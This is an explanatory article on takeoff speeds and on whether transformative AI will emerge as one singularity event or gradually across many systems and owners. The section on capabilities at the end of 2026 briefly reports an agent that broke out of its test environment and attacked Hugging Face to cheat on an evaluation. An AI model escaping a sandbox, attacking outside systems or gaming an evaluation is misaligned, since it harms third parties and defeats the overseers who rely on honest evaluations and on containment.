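# Gradual and distributed emergence of transformative AI

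## Background: the singularity as a single event

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. For about sixty years, the best-known account of its arrival has been that it will come suddenly. In this account, researchers build a machine that outperforms people at every kind of thinking, the machine designs a better one, and soon people can neither follow nor predict what happens. Writers call this event, or the period it begins, the singularity. In a rival account, a change of the same size could come in many small steps, spread over many AI systems and the institutions that use them, with no single date of arrival. Judging the rival account requires knowing what the older one includes and which parts of it are supported by arguments.

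### Good's argument

The argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any person.
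2. People designed the first such machine, so it lies within the reach of human designers. A better designer can reach further, and can therefore design a machine better than itself.
3. The new machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it.
4. If every machine does what it is able to do, the result is a series of ever more capable machines, which Good called an "intelligence explosion".

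Good left the second step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out much later, in a paper on exactly which premises the conclusion requires. Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote this line often omit the condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

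Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the path to the singularity into three stages. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that AI will come before long, that AI+ will follow soon after it, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise assumes that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. The argument also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems. Chalmers acknowledged that this is a simplification and that someone might deny it, as several people have.

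Even if all of Good's premises are granted, his reasoning implies a series of increasingly intelligent machines, but the passage gives no reason to expect the steps to be large or quick. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder is a mathematical and empirical question that the definition of an ultraintelligent machine cannot settle.

### Vinge and the failure of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and brought it to a wider audience ten years later with an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

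Good had written about what machines would become able to do, but Vinge asked how they would affect people's ability to predict the future. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would outpace people roughly as much as people outpace animals. Human forecasters assume that human minds set the pace of invention, so their methods would stop working once something else set it. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

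The word had an earlier, looser use. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. The term is still ambiguous. Chalmers distinguished a loose sense (ever-faster change with unpredictable results), a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and a moderate one that amounts to Good's intelligence explosion. In the sense closest to Vinge's, the singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future fail.

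### Why it looks like one event

Good's and Vinge's writings together suggest that a single machine will cross a single threshold and that rapid change will follow. It helps to consider these three ideas separately because they are not equally well supported.

Good wrote of "the first" ultraintelligent machine, and the rest of his argument starts from its existence. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects the image that grew out of this, a "single, titanic mind" that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. Good's reasoning does not require a single machine, since a large collection of systems that together designed better systems would start the same series. Vinge did not insist on one machine either, and his essay included superhuman computers as only one of four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks, together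 with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity, links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought that the internet was moving fastest of the projects on his list and might bring on the singularity first.

Good's definition suggests a threshold that a machine could cross on a particular date, because it requires the machine to surpass everyone at *all* intellectual activities. But his argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was superb at designing AI would start the series even if it was hopeless at writing novels. Designing AI is itself a bundle of jobs, which machines could take over one at a time.

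Vinge expected the old rules to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", faster than in any technical revolution so far, after a trigger that might surprise even the researchers who caused it. He asked what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two later. Good's argument does not imply such a rapid change. In his version of the argument, Chalmers took "soon after" to mean "within decades", though he allowed that years would not be an unreasonable guess. An intelligence explosion that took forty years would satisfy Chalmers's premises without the sudden change Vinge expected.

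Vinge also expected that, before the singularity, machines would replace people in higher and higher jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace in perhaps eighteen months rather than decades. So even in this essay, the change is gradual until an abrupt final step. The single machine and the single threshold seem to be conveniences of wording, and the argument loses little without them. The real disagreement is about speed. If the last stretch is fast enough, people would still remember it as an event, even after a slow approach.

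### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Later writers needed names for the stages, and they have not agreed on where the lines go.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all of these tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a lower threshold, about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The study adds that the first system to reach this threshold will already be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are. People using these two definitions could watch the same system and disagree by years about when AGI arrived.

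*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition compares it with human performance in general, while Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations. By their definition, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They also say that one superintelligence can consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes it hard to say what "one machine" means.

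*Transformative AI* works differently, because it refers to effects and leaves the design of the system open. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Roughly, it covers any AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI technology passes if it meets any one of these conditions:

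- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

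AI could be transformative before AGI exists, or without it, because the definition doesn't require a machine to resemble a person or match people at every task. Karnofsky's examples include systems that lack many ordinary human abilities but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. The standard is still very high. Open Philanthropy later complained that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because it sounds like the widespread talk of a "4th industrial revolution."

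*Takeoff* is the course of AI progress from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and people describe it by its speed and shape. *Recursive self-improvement*, the modern form of Good's mechanism, is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. In its full form, no human takes part. Genewein and colleagues think one weaker form, in which AI systems produce or select training data for their successors, is plausibly already under way.

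### Models, tools and agents

Developers today build systems with several parts, rather than the single machine Good imagined. The differences between these parts matter for any claim about where an ability is located.

The central component is a *trained model*, which is a neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, so nobody sets the weights by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

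A language model on its own can only turn text into more text, so it cannot open a file or look anything up. Developers therefore connect it to ordinary software that offers it tools. To use one, the model writes a short request in an agreed format, known as a *tool call*, such as an instruction to search the web for a phrase or run a piece of code. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

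That software is the *scaffold*. Besides tools, it can give the model instructions, a memory that outlasts a single conversation, and other agents to work with. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop inside a scaffold, so that it can choose an action, see the result and continue towards a goal. Suppose a user types one sentence asking an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing. The model requests the error log, reads it, changes a line of code and has the scaffold run the tests. Two tests fail, so it tries a different change, and it stops when all of them pass.

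GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A developer can make such a system more capable by improving the software around the models, without changing the models' weights.

### What AI systems do at the end of 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein and colleagues) lists recent AI results that would have looked absurd two years earlier. AI systems have proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They have also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed-ups that quantum computers can offer, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They have produced hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts, many of them also formalised in Lean. In software, AI translated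 a codebase of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that let a user gain forbidden privileges, confirmed them and drafted the repairs. Agents have also done things that nobody asked for. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Work at the frontier still takes a great deal of money and computing power, and Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

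### Must it be one event?

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun, and so did Elon Musk. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks more cautiously of standing in its "foothills". They may not all mean the same thing. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is a much weaker condition than the collapse of prediction that Vinge described. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about the Hugging Face attack, set a stricter condition than Axios, requiring an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The agent in that attack had been pursuing a task that people gave it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

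In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the transformation would unfold gradually, as each new ability became routine. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees with Altman and Musk about the present but agrees with Altman that the change will be gradual. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, that progress has been large on some and small on others, and that there will probably be no "single magic moment" for later generations to look back on. Evans and colleagues also reject the assumption, flagged by Chalmers, that intelligence is a single quantity. They conclude that governments that plan for one enormous mind may be trying to prevent a technology that will never exist.

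Agreement among people who disagree about so much else is some evidence that they are right, but not proof. Good's mechanism may well be real, and if it runs fast enough, the years of small steps before it will matter less than what it produces. The question is whether an AI-driven change as large as the industrial revolution must come as a single event or could happen in pieces across many systems.

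## What "gradual" and "distributed" mean

"Gradual" and "distributed" are separate properties, though writers often treat them as one. "Gradual" describes how steeply something rises over time and whether it jumps. "Distributed" describes whether an ability is in one machine or thousands, and under one owner or many. A transition that happened in pieces across many systems would be both, but either can be true without the other. Smooth AI progress, for instance, would not necessarily mean that many people share control of the result.

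### Gradual in what respect

A curve of AI's emergence could plot capability (what the systems can do), social effects (how much life and work change) or human control (how much people still decide). One of these can change without the others.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an analysis from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, gives a deliberately cartoonish example in which capability, measured by a test, rises smoothly while usefulness jumps. A large language model scores 99.9% on a prediction test where a smaller one scored 99%, in line with the earlier trend. But the large model can plan a year ahead and the small one only a day. The large one could run a company, while the small one could write news articles and not much else.

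An AI system might also appear overnight but take years to affect the economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points to electricity and information technology, where firms first had to reorganise, and measured productivity dipped before it rose.

Human control could also change at a different pace from capability. An air-defence system might improve a little every month for ten years while officers make every decision to fire, until a minister signs an order that lets it fire by itself. Control would then change suddenly even though capability had grown gradually. Conversely, a bank could buy a far better loan-assessment system in one purchase, then let it approve slightly larger loans each year until nobody on the staff could assess a loan.

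AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump in progress by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 500 at once, that would be a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that single advances worth more than about ten years of progress are rare, at least on measures that people naturally care about. By this standard, a tenfold gain in one year is not a jump in a field that gains tenfold every year, so progress can be extremely fast without any jumps.

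### Christiano's test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that uses the world economy. As AI Impacts reports it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. If output grows at a constant yearly rate *g* and doubles in *n* years, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, which gives these rates:

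| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| 23 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, almost every takeoff would meet the definition, because any year in which output doubles is also part of several four-year intervals in which it at least doubles, unless output falls in the other three years.

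Suppose growth is 3% in an ordinary year, and then 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 100% in the following years. Over the four years before the last one, output multiplies by 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48, or about 2.2. This takeoff is "slow", although only five years separate an ordinary year from one in which the world economy doubles. Three years at 3%, one at 50% and then one at 100% would fail the test, because output would grow only 64% in the four years before the doubling.

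The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the same words for different timescales. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. The five-year example would be moderate for Bostrom and slow for Christiano. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that readers will take "slow" to mean that advanced AI is further away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. That seems right, because Christiano's test is about the order of two doublings, and a world that passes it could reach either doubling sooner than a world that fails.

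A regular process can look abrupt when measured by total output. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can substitute for any human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is fixed at 100, AI output rises from about 1 to 4, 11, 33 and then 100 over four years, matching human output, and reaches 300 a year later. Total output grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in those five years. With a little ordinary growth in human output added, this example passes Christiano's test. But economists who looked only at total output would see nothing remarkable in the first year and a doubling of the economy four years later.

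The answer also depends on where one starts measuring. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the researcher Tom Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 50% chance that this takes less than three years, and 25% that it takes less than one. If takeoff is instead measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, the chance that it takes less than three years falls to about 30%. The estimates differ because Davidson expects AI to take over research before the rest of the economy, so progress is already speeding up by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

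### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

"Hard takeoff" can refer to either of two jumps, which Garfinkel (2020) named separately in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. In *sudden emergence*, AI systems matter little until an extremely capable one appears quite abruptly. In *explosive aftermath*, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once a highly capable system exists. Issawiki's page *Sudden emergence* describes the two as a discontinuity *to* AGI and a discontinuity *from* it.

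Whether AI arrives gradually does not determine whether it improves gradually afterward. A laboratory might unexpectedly build a human-level system and then find that every further improvement takes years of experiments. Or AI might take over one job after another for twenty years, and only then begin to improve itself rapidly.

In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview from the same year, Garfinkel calls the sudden version "brain in a box". In this scenario, the world goes within a month, or even a day, from having only narrow and fairly unimportant systems to having one with roughly human abilities across the board. Under the alternative, "smooth expansion", systems handle more tasks each year and individual systems become more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it has probably been better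 than people at most of those things for some time, and other very capable systems already exist. Not much would change on the first day that some system could do everything.

Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump of the "brain in a box" kind below 10%. He gave at least a one in three chance that the pace of change would eventually become radically faster, as today's is compared with that of a few centuries ago. A much faster pace need not arrive suddenly. Economies now change much faster than they did before industrialisation, but that acceleration took hundreds of years. If AI does bring a much faster world, Garfinkel gave less than a 5% chance that the shift would take two years or less. His distinctions have held up better than his probabilities, which he described as rough and which predate the systems that made large language models famous.

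*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes between a discontinuity, an intelligence explosion, the speed of economic growth and the spread of AI, and uses these distinctions to classify four views. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that transformative AI will emerge suddenly, and the economist Robin Hanson has debated this with him.

| View | Jump around human level | Intelligence explosion | Economic growth | Many comparably powerful systems |
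| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | No |
| Christiano | No | Yes | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Yes |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months | Yes |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer | Yes |

Christiano accepts Good's intelligence explosion but rejects the jump before it. Hanson rejects both but still expects an economy that doubles within months. Christiano, Hanson and the sceptic all expect gradual progress, but their expectations differ so much that the word "gradual" conveys very little about them.

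### Distributed over what

An ability can be spread over components, owners or places. A rough test for components is to take them away one by one. If no single component could do the job alone, the ability belongs to the whole. Distribution over owners depends on how many people or organisations can decide what the system does. Location matters to anyone who wants to regulate the machines, attack them or switch them off. It can vary separately from ownership, since one company may run its model in data centres on three continents, while fifty rival companies may rent chips in the same building.

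The literature uses "distributed" in more than one of these senses. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, AI is distributed if many comparably powerful systems exist and no leading project or small group of projects holds nearly all the capability. Tomašev and colleagues focus mainly on components, particularly patchwork AGI, in which a network of narrower agents has a general ability that none of them has alone. If a hundred companies each owned an AGI, AI would be distributed in the first sense, but in the second sense there would be a hundred concentrated systems. A patchwork owned entirely by one company could be distributed in the second sense but not the first.

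### Four combinations

With owners as the measure, gradual or sudden progress can go with distributed or concentrated AI, which gives four possible worlds.

The gradual and distributed picture is close to Hanson's view, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it. In this scenario, many inventors contribute improvements over decades, and companies and governments adopt them for their own reasons. People have time to test systems slightly weaker than themselves before stronger ones arrive. But competition decides most outcomes, and no one can steer the whole process.

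Progress can be just as gradual when one company controls the technology. Suppose each new model costs twice as much to train as the last. Companies drop out one at a time until only one is left, selling a slightly better model every few months to every hospital, bank and ministry in the world. No release is a shock, but eventually a large part of the world's work depends on one board of directors. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously: high fixed costs keep competitors out, and if more hardware brings large gains, a leader can extend its lead by reinvesting its profits in hardware.

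Most people picture the sudden and concentrated world when they hear "singularity". *Foom & Doom 1* defends a version of it in which researchers find a fairly simple core of intelligence that today's language models lack. A far more powerful kind of AI that needs much less computing power then appears in one place, and society is unprepared for it.

Sudden and distributed emergence is the least familiar combination, and none of the four views in the table includes it. If progress depends on a jump, some project will presumably make the jump first and be alone for a while. The combination is more plausible if the sudden change is in adoption. Tomašev and colleagues describe how common standards could cut the cost of connecting agents to nearly nothing, after which the network of agents might grow more complex very rapidly. Thousands of firms could then connect agents they already own within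 a few months, without any laboratory making a breakthrough. The combination is also more plausible if rivals can copy a discovery within weeks, because the discoverer's lead would then be short.

The two dimensions are independent by definition, but in practice a sudden jump in capabilities makes concentration more likely. The outcome is much less certain when progress is gradual, because rivals have time to catch up but leaders also have time to buy them.

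### One company, a million copies

A company could plausibly run a million copies of one model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If that continued for six years, a developer that followed the trend could run a million copies of a current model for every one it runs today. They warn that more advanced models may each need much more computing power, which would allow fewer copies.

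The case is concentrated in terms of owners, but whether it is concentrated in terms of components depends on the ability in question. Each copy can translate a contract, so the company could still translate contracts with only one copy running, though far fewer of them. Redesigning a national power grid in a week might take thousands of copies dividing up the work, in which case only the group would have that ability.

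A million copies would also act less independently than a million employees do. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents built on one base model may conflict less with one another, and that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with each of them directly, without layers of management. The company could change them all with one update, and one flaw could affect them all. Power is therefore concentrated in this case, and having many copies protects only against hardware failures.

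The timing depends on how much hardware the company already has. If it has to build data centres first, the copies arrive over years. If it already owns enough chips when the model is finished, it could start most of the million copies within days, and a steady improvement in the model would lead to a sudden increase in the work it did.

### Weak agents and a new coordinating program

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could form gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when a new coordinating program is better at matching tasks to agents and tools. In the sudden case, a network of individually unimpressive agents could gain a wide range of new abilities overnight.

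*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen. Pairs of agents repeatedly play a game in which each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents that randomise independently, each playing the best response to the other, average 2.5, so the group gains if its members settle into complementary roles. To do this, each agent carries a record of its past behaviour, and its partner sees a noisy version of that record. The agent with the higher standing goes and the other defers, and these actions feed back into their records.

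Whether roles emerge depends on the product of four factors: how long the records persist, how well agents process what they see, how clear the signal is, and how strong the shared conventions are. Small differences between agents fade if the product is below 1, but if it is above 1 they reinforce themselves and the population splits into roles. If the product is 0.8, making the signal 30% clearer raises it to 1.04. The platform's operator could do that without changing how any agent reasons. When the agents play many such games at once, the roles may appear one after another or in a rapid cascade, depending on the relative strengths of the conventions.

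This theory describes a simple game, and sorting agents into leaders and followers is far simpler than general intelligence. But it shows that steady improvement in one part of a system can abruptly change the whole system, even when the individual agents don't change. A forecaster who tested the agents one by one would miss this change.

The overnight case is therefore sudden in capability, although the agents and tools behind it accumulated gradually. It is distributed over components, but if removing the coordinating program eliminates the new abilities, that program is a single point of control, and its owner may matter more than the owners of all the agents. Tomašev and colleagues also consider it possible that agents could find and hire one another directly, and such a network would have no single point of control.

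### Steady progress behind closed doors

In the last case, a laboratory's models improve by a similar amount every month, but the laboratory releases nothing for two years. Its staff see steady progress, while everyone else sees no change and then two years of progress at once. Progress is gradual when measured by the best capability that exists, but sudden when measured by the best capability that the public can use.

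*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that secrecy becomes more attractive to laboratories when competitors are racing, and when a developer gains more from using an innovation itself than from selling it. Both conditions become more likely as AI gets better at AI research, so the gap between the two curves could widen just when outsiders most need to see the inner one. Secrecy also makes distributed emergence less likely, since competitors cannot copy what they have not seen.

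A large batch can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that came in a single batch. A mathematician who saw them all at once could not tell whether the ability behind them had grown over a week or a year.

The laboratory's own records are the right evidence for whether capability grows gradually, and by that measure this case is gradual. It counts as sudden for social effects, because schools, courts and employers would have no more time to adapt than if a single breakthrough had produced the whole step on the day of release. The laboratory would get most of the benefits that people usually expect from gradual progress, such as early warnings and the chance to learn from small failures.

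## The argument for an incremental transition

No single paper does for the incremental transition what Good's did for the intelligence explosion. Several writers have defended parts of the case, and together their reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability grows by many increments, in many systems.
2. Much of AI's useful ability comes from combining systems with each other, with tools and with people.
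3. People and organisations adopt each increment when it pays for itself.
4. The increments add up to a change as large as the one that Good and Vinge foresaw.

Therefore, no single event need mark the change.

The word "need" makes this a modest conclusion. It could still be true if a laboratory made a dramatic breakthrough next year, because the same change might have come without the breakthrough. Most defenders want to make the stronger claim that the change probably *will* come in pieces, which requires the premises to hold throughout the transition.

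The argument also doesn't establish how fast the transition would be. A system that gets 10% better at each step is about a hundred times better after 48 steps, which would take about half a century at one step a year or eleven months at one step a week.

### General ability as a collection of services

The engineer Eric Drexler gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. A translation system, for example, might need to know a great deal about history and chemistry to translate superbly, but it would still only turn one text into another.

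Drexler argues that if advanced AI is possible at all, it will gradually automate and speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do, so AI research will accelerate. This research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as devising training methods, building tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. In 2019, programs could already search for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

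In Drexler's model, general ability is one more service, that of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that detects a rare eye disease. One system interprets the request and asks questions about it. Others suggest designs, then build and test the software, and another monitors it in use and collects complaints. The hospital gets a fixed program that does one thing. If people could get a program for any task in this way, the services together could do whatever an AGI could do, although no program among them would be an AGI. Drexler wrote in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that the "C" for "comprehensive" does the work of the "G" in AGI.

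The model depends on separating learning from performance, which people cannot do but software developers do routinely. A developer can pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better system on millions of miles of driving a day, and send every car the new version. In the same way, an industry whose tools keep getting better can sustain Good's loop without any machine that redesigns itself. Drexler thought such an industry could produce self-improving agents but would not need them to keep going.

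An incremental transition could still be fast. Drexler expected the feedback to tighten until AI developed at a pace with "no obvious limits", and he warned that ordinary harms such as system failures, abuse and economic disruption would probably arrive sooner than people expected. He also recommended the services model as a safer way to build AI, so it is both a forecast and a proposal.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, a review of his own report, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one large language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument that building broad ability into a single system would be needlessly complicated. He also thought that general agents were easier to develop than he had supposed,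 and that people would probably build them. His claim that general ability *can* exist without a general agent still stands, but he lost much of his reason for expecting developers to prefer that approach.

### Wonders that become routine

Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes how people's expectations adjust as they live through the transition. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and very soon they want to know when it will write a beautiful novel. After it makes a good medical diagnosis, they ask when it will find cures. In Altman's account, the singularity happens "bit by bit", and nobody experiences it as a break because each advance becomes normal before the next one comes. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the break in Ray Kurzweil's version, by contrast, is unmistakable.

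Altman also says that exponential progress looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. If ability doubles every year, each year's gain equals everything achieved before it. The progress ahead would therefore look equally steep every year, so people can't tell from its steepness whether a special moment has arrived.

But the essay also lists several feedback loops that could make progress faster than exponential. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which Altman calls a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. Revenue pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots. He mentions the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. Progress at that rate could still be smooth, but people would have very little time to adjust. He expects the process to feel manageable mostly because people have adapted well before,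 for example when jobs changed after the industrial revolution.

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Altman does set two large conditions, that society first solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term) and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also runs a company that benefits if people are calm about its products. But his narrower forecasts of how progress would look have been good so far. He said that 2026 would probably bring systems that can find new insights, and the year's mathematical results are such insights, while most people's daily lives have gone on much as before.

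### Earlier jumps in collective intelligence

Evans and colleagues support the premise about combination by arguing that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new social unit of thinking, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this series, with people and AI agents working in many shifting combinations, and they compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city.

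The researchers also describe something similar inside individual models. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, resembles a debate on hard problems, with questions and corrections from different viewpoints. After deliberately strengthening this pattern, the researchers concluded that it accounts for part of the models' advantage in accuracy. This behaviour increases by itself when training rewards a model only for correct answers.

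This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that advanced AI will be spread over many systems. The debate takes place in the text that one model generates. One company can own that model, and nobody could divide it into separate debaters. A single machine of the kind Good described could debate itself in the same way.

### A series of transformations

The Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* is more cautious. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating over the next few years. If it does, they think that instead of one transformative step caused by the introduction of human-level AGI, there might be a *series* of transformations, as AI brings breakthroughs in one area of science and technology after another.

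They do not treat human-level AI as an endpoint, and they describe four routes beyond it: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. Several could operate at once. But a series of transformations differs from Altman's bit-by-bit change, because each one could itself be a shock. For example, cheap fusion power one year and a cure for most cancers the next would be two distinct events, even if historians never agreed on which was the singularity.

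Genewein and colleagues also explain how even a single breakthrough could have gradual effects. They estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year because of better hardware and algorithms. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. At first only a government or a giant company could pay for it, then a medium-sized firm, and eventually almost anyone. They call the result "cognitive industrialisation" and think some degree of it is highly plausible even if the best models stop improving. However, they warn that the most useful work may keep moving to larger and more expensive models, especially in contests such as cyber-defence, where both sides want the best model.

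### Apes, humans and the size of the steps

Recent progress in AI supports the premise that capability grows incrementally. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a fixed standard has fallen by about a factor of three each year. Most of the decline came from many small changes, and much less came from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

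Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that small changes must have small effects, and human evolution is his main example. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same general layout. The two lineages separated some six or seven million years ago, a short time compared with the hundreds of millions of years that animal brains had already been evolving. But humans are far more than three times as good as chimpanzees at technology, and have even gone to the Moon. If a larger brain and some modest redesign made that difference, an AI developer who enlarges and adjusts a model might also reach a point where a small change has enormous effects.

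Christiano replied, in the 2018 essay that introduced his test of economic doublings, that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in their surroundings, not ones that were good at technology or science. Humans' advantage over chimpanzees is much smaller at the things chimpanzees evolved to do. Easy ways to improve technological ability could therefore go unused for millions of years, until conditions changed to favour them. AI developers, however, aim directly at usefulness. If an easy change would make a model vastly better at programming, somebody has probably looked for it already, and a slightly worse version is probably already on sale.

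Christiano's reply is convincing for abilities that developers measure and customers pay for, but less so for abilities that nobody tests. Developers also optimise for substitutes, such as benchmark scores, and could overlook something important for the same reason evolution did. A jump like the one from apes to humans would then require a neglected ability that mattered a great deal, which is possible but becomes less likely as more people search for such abilities.

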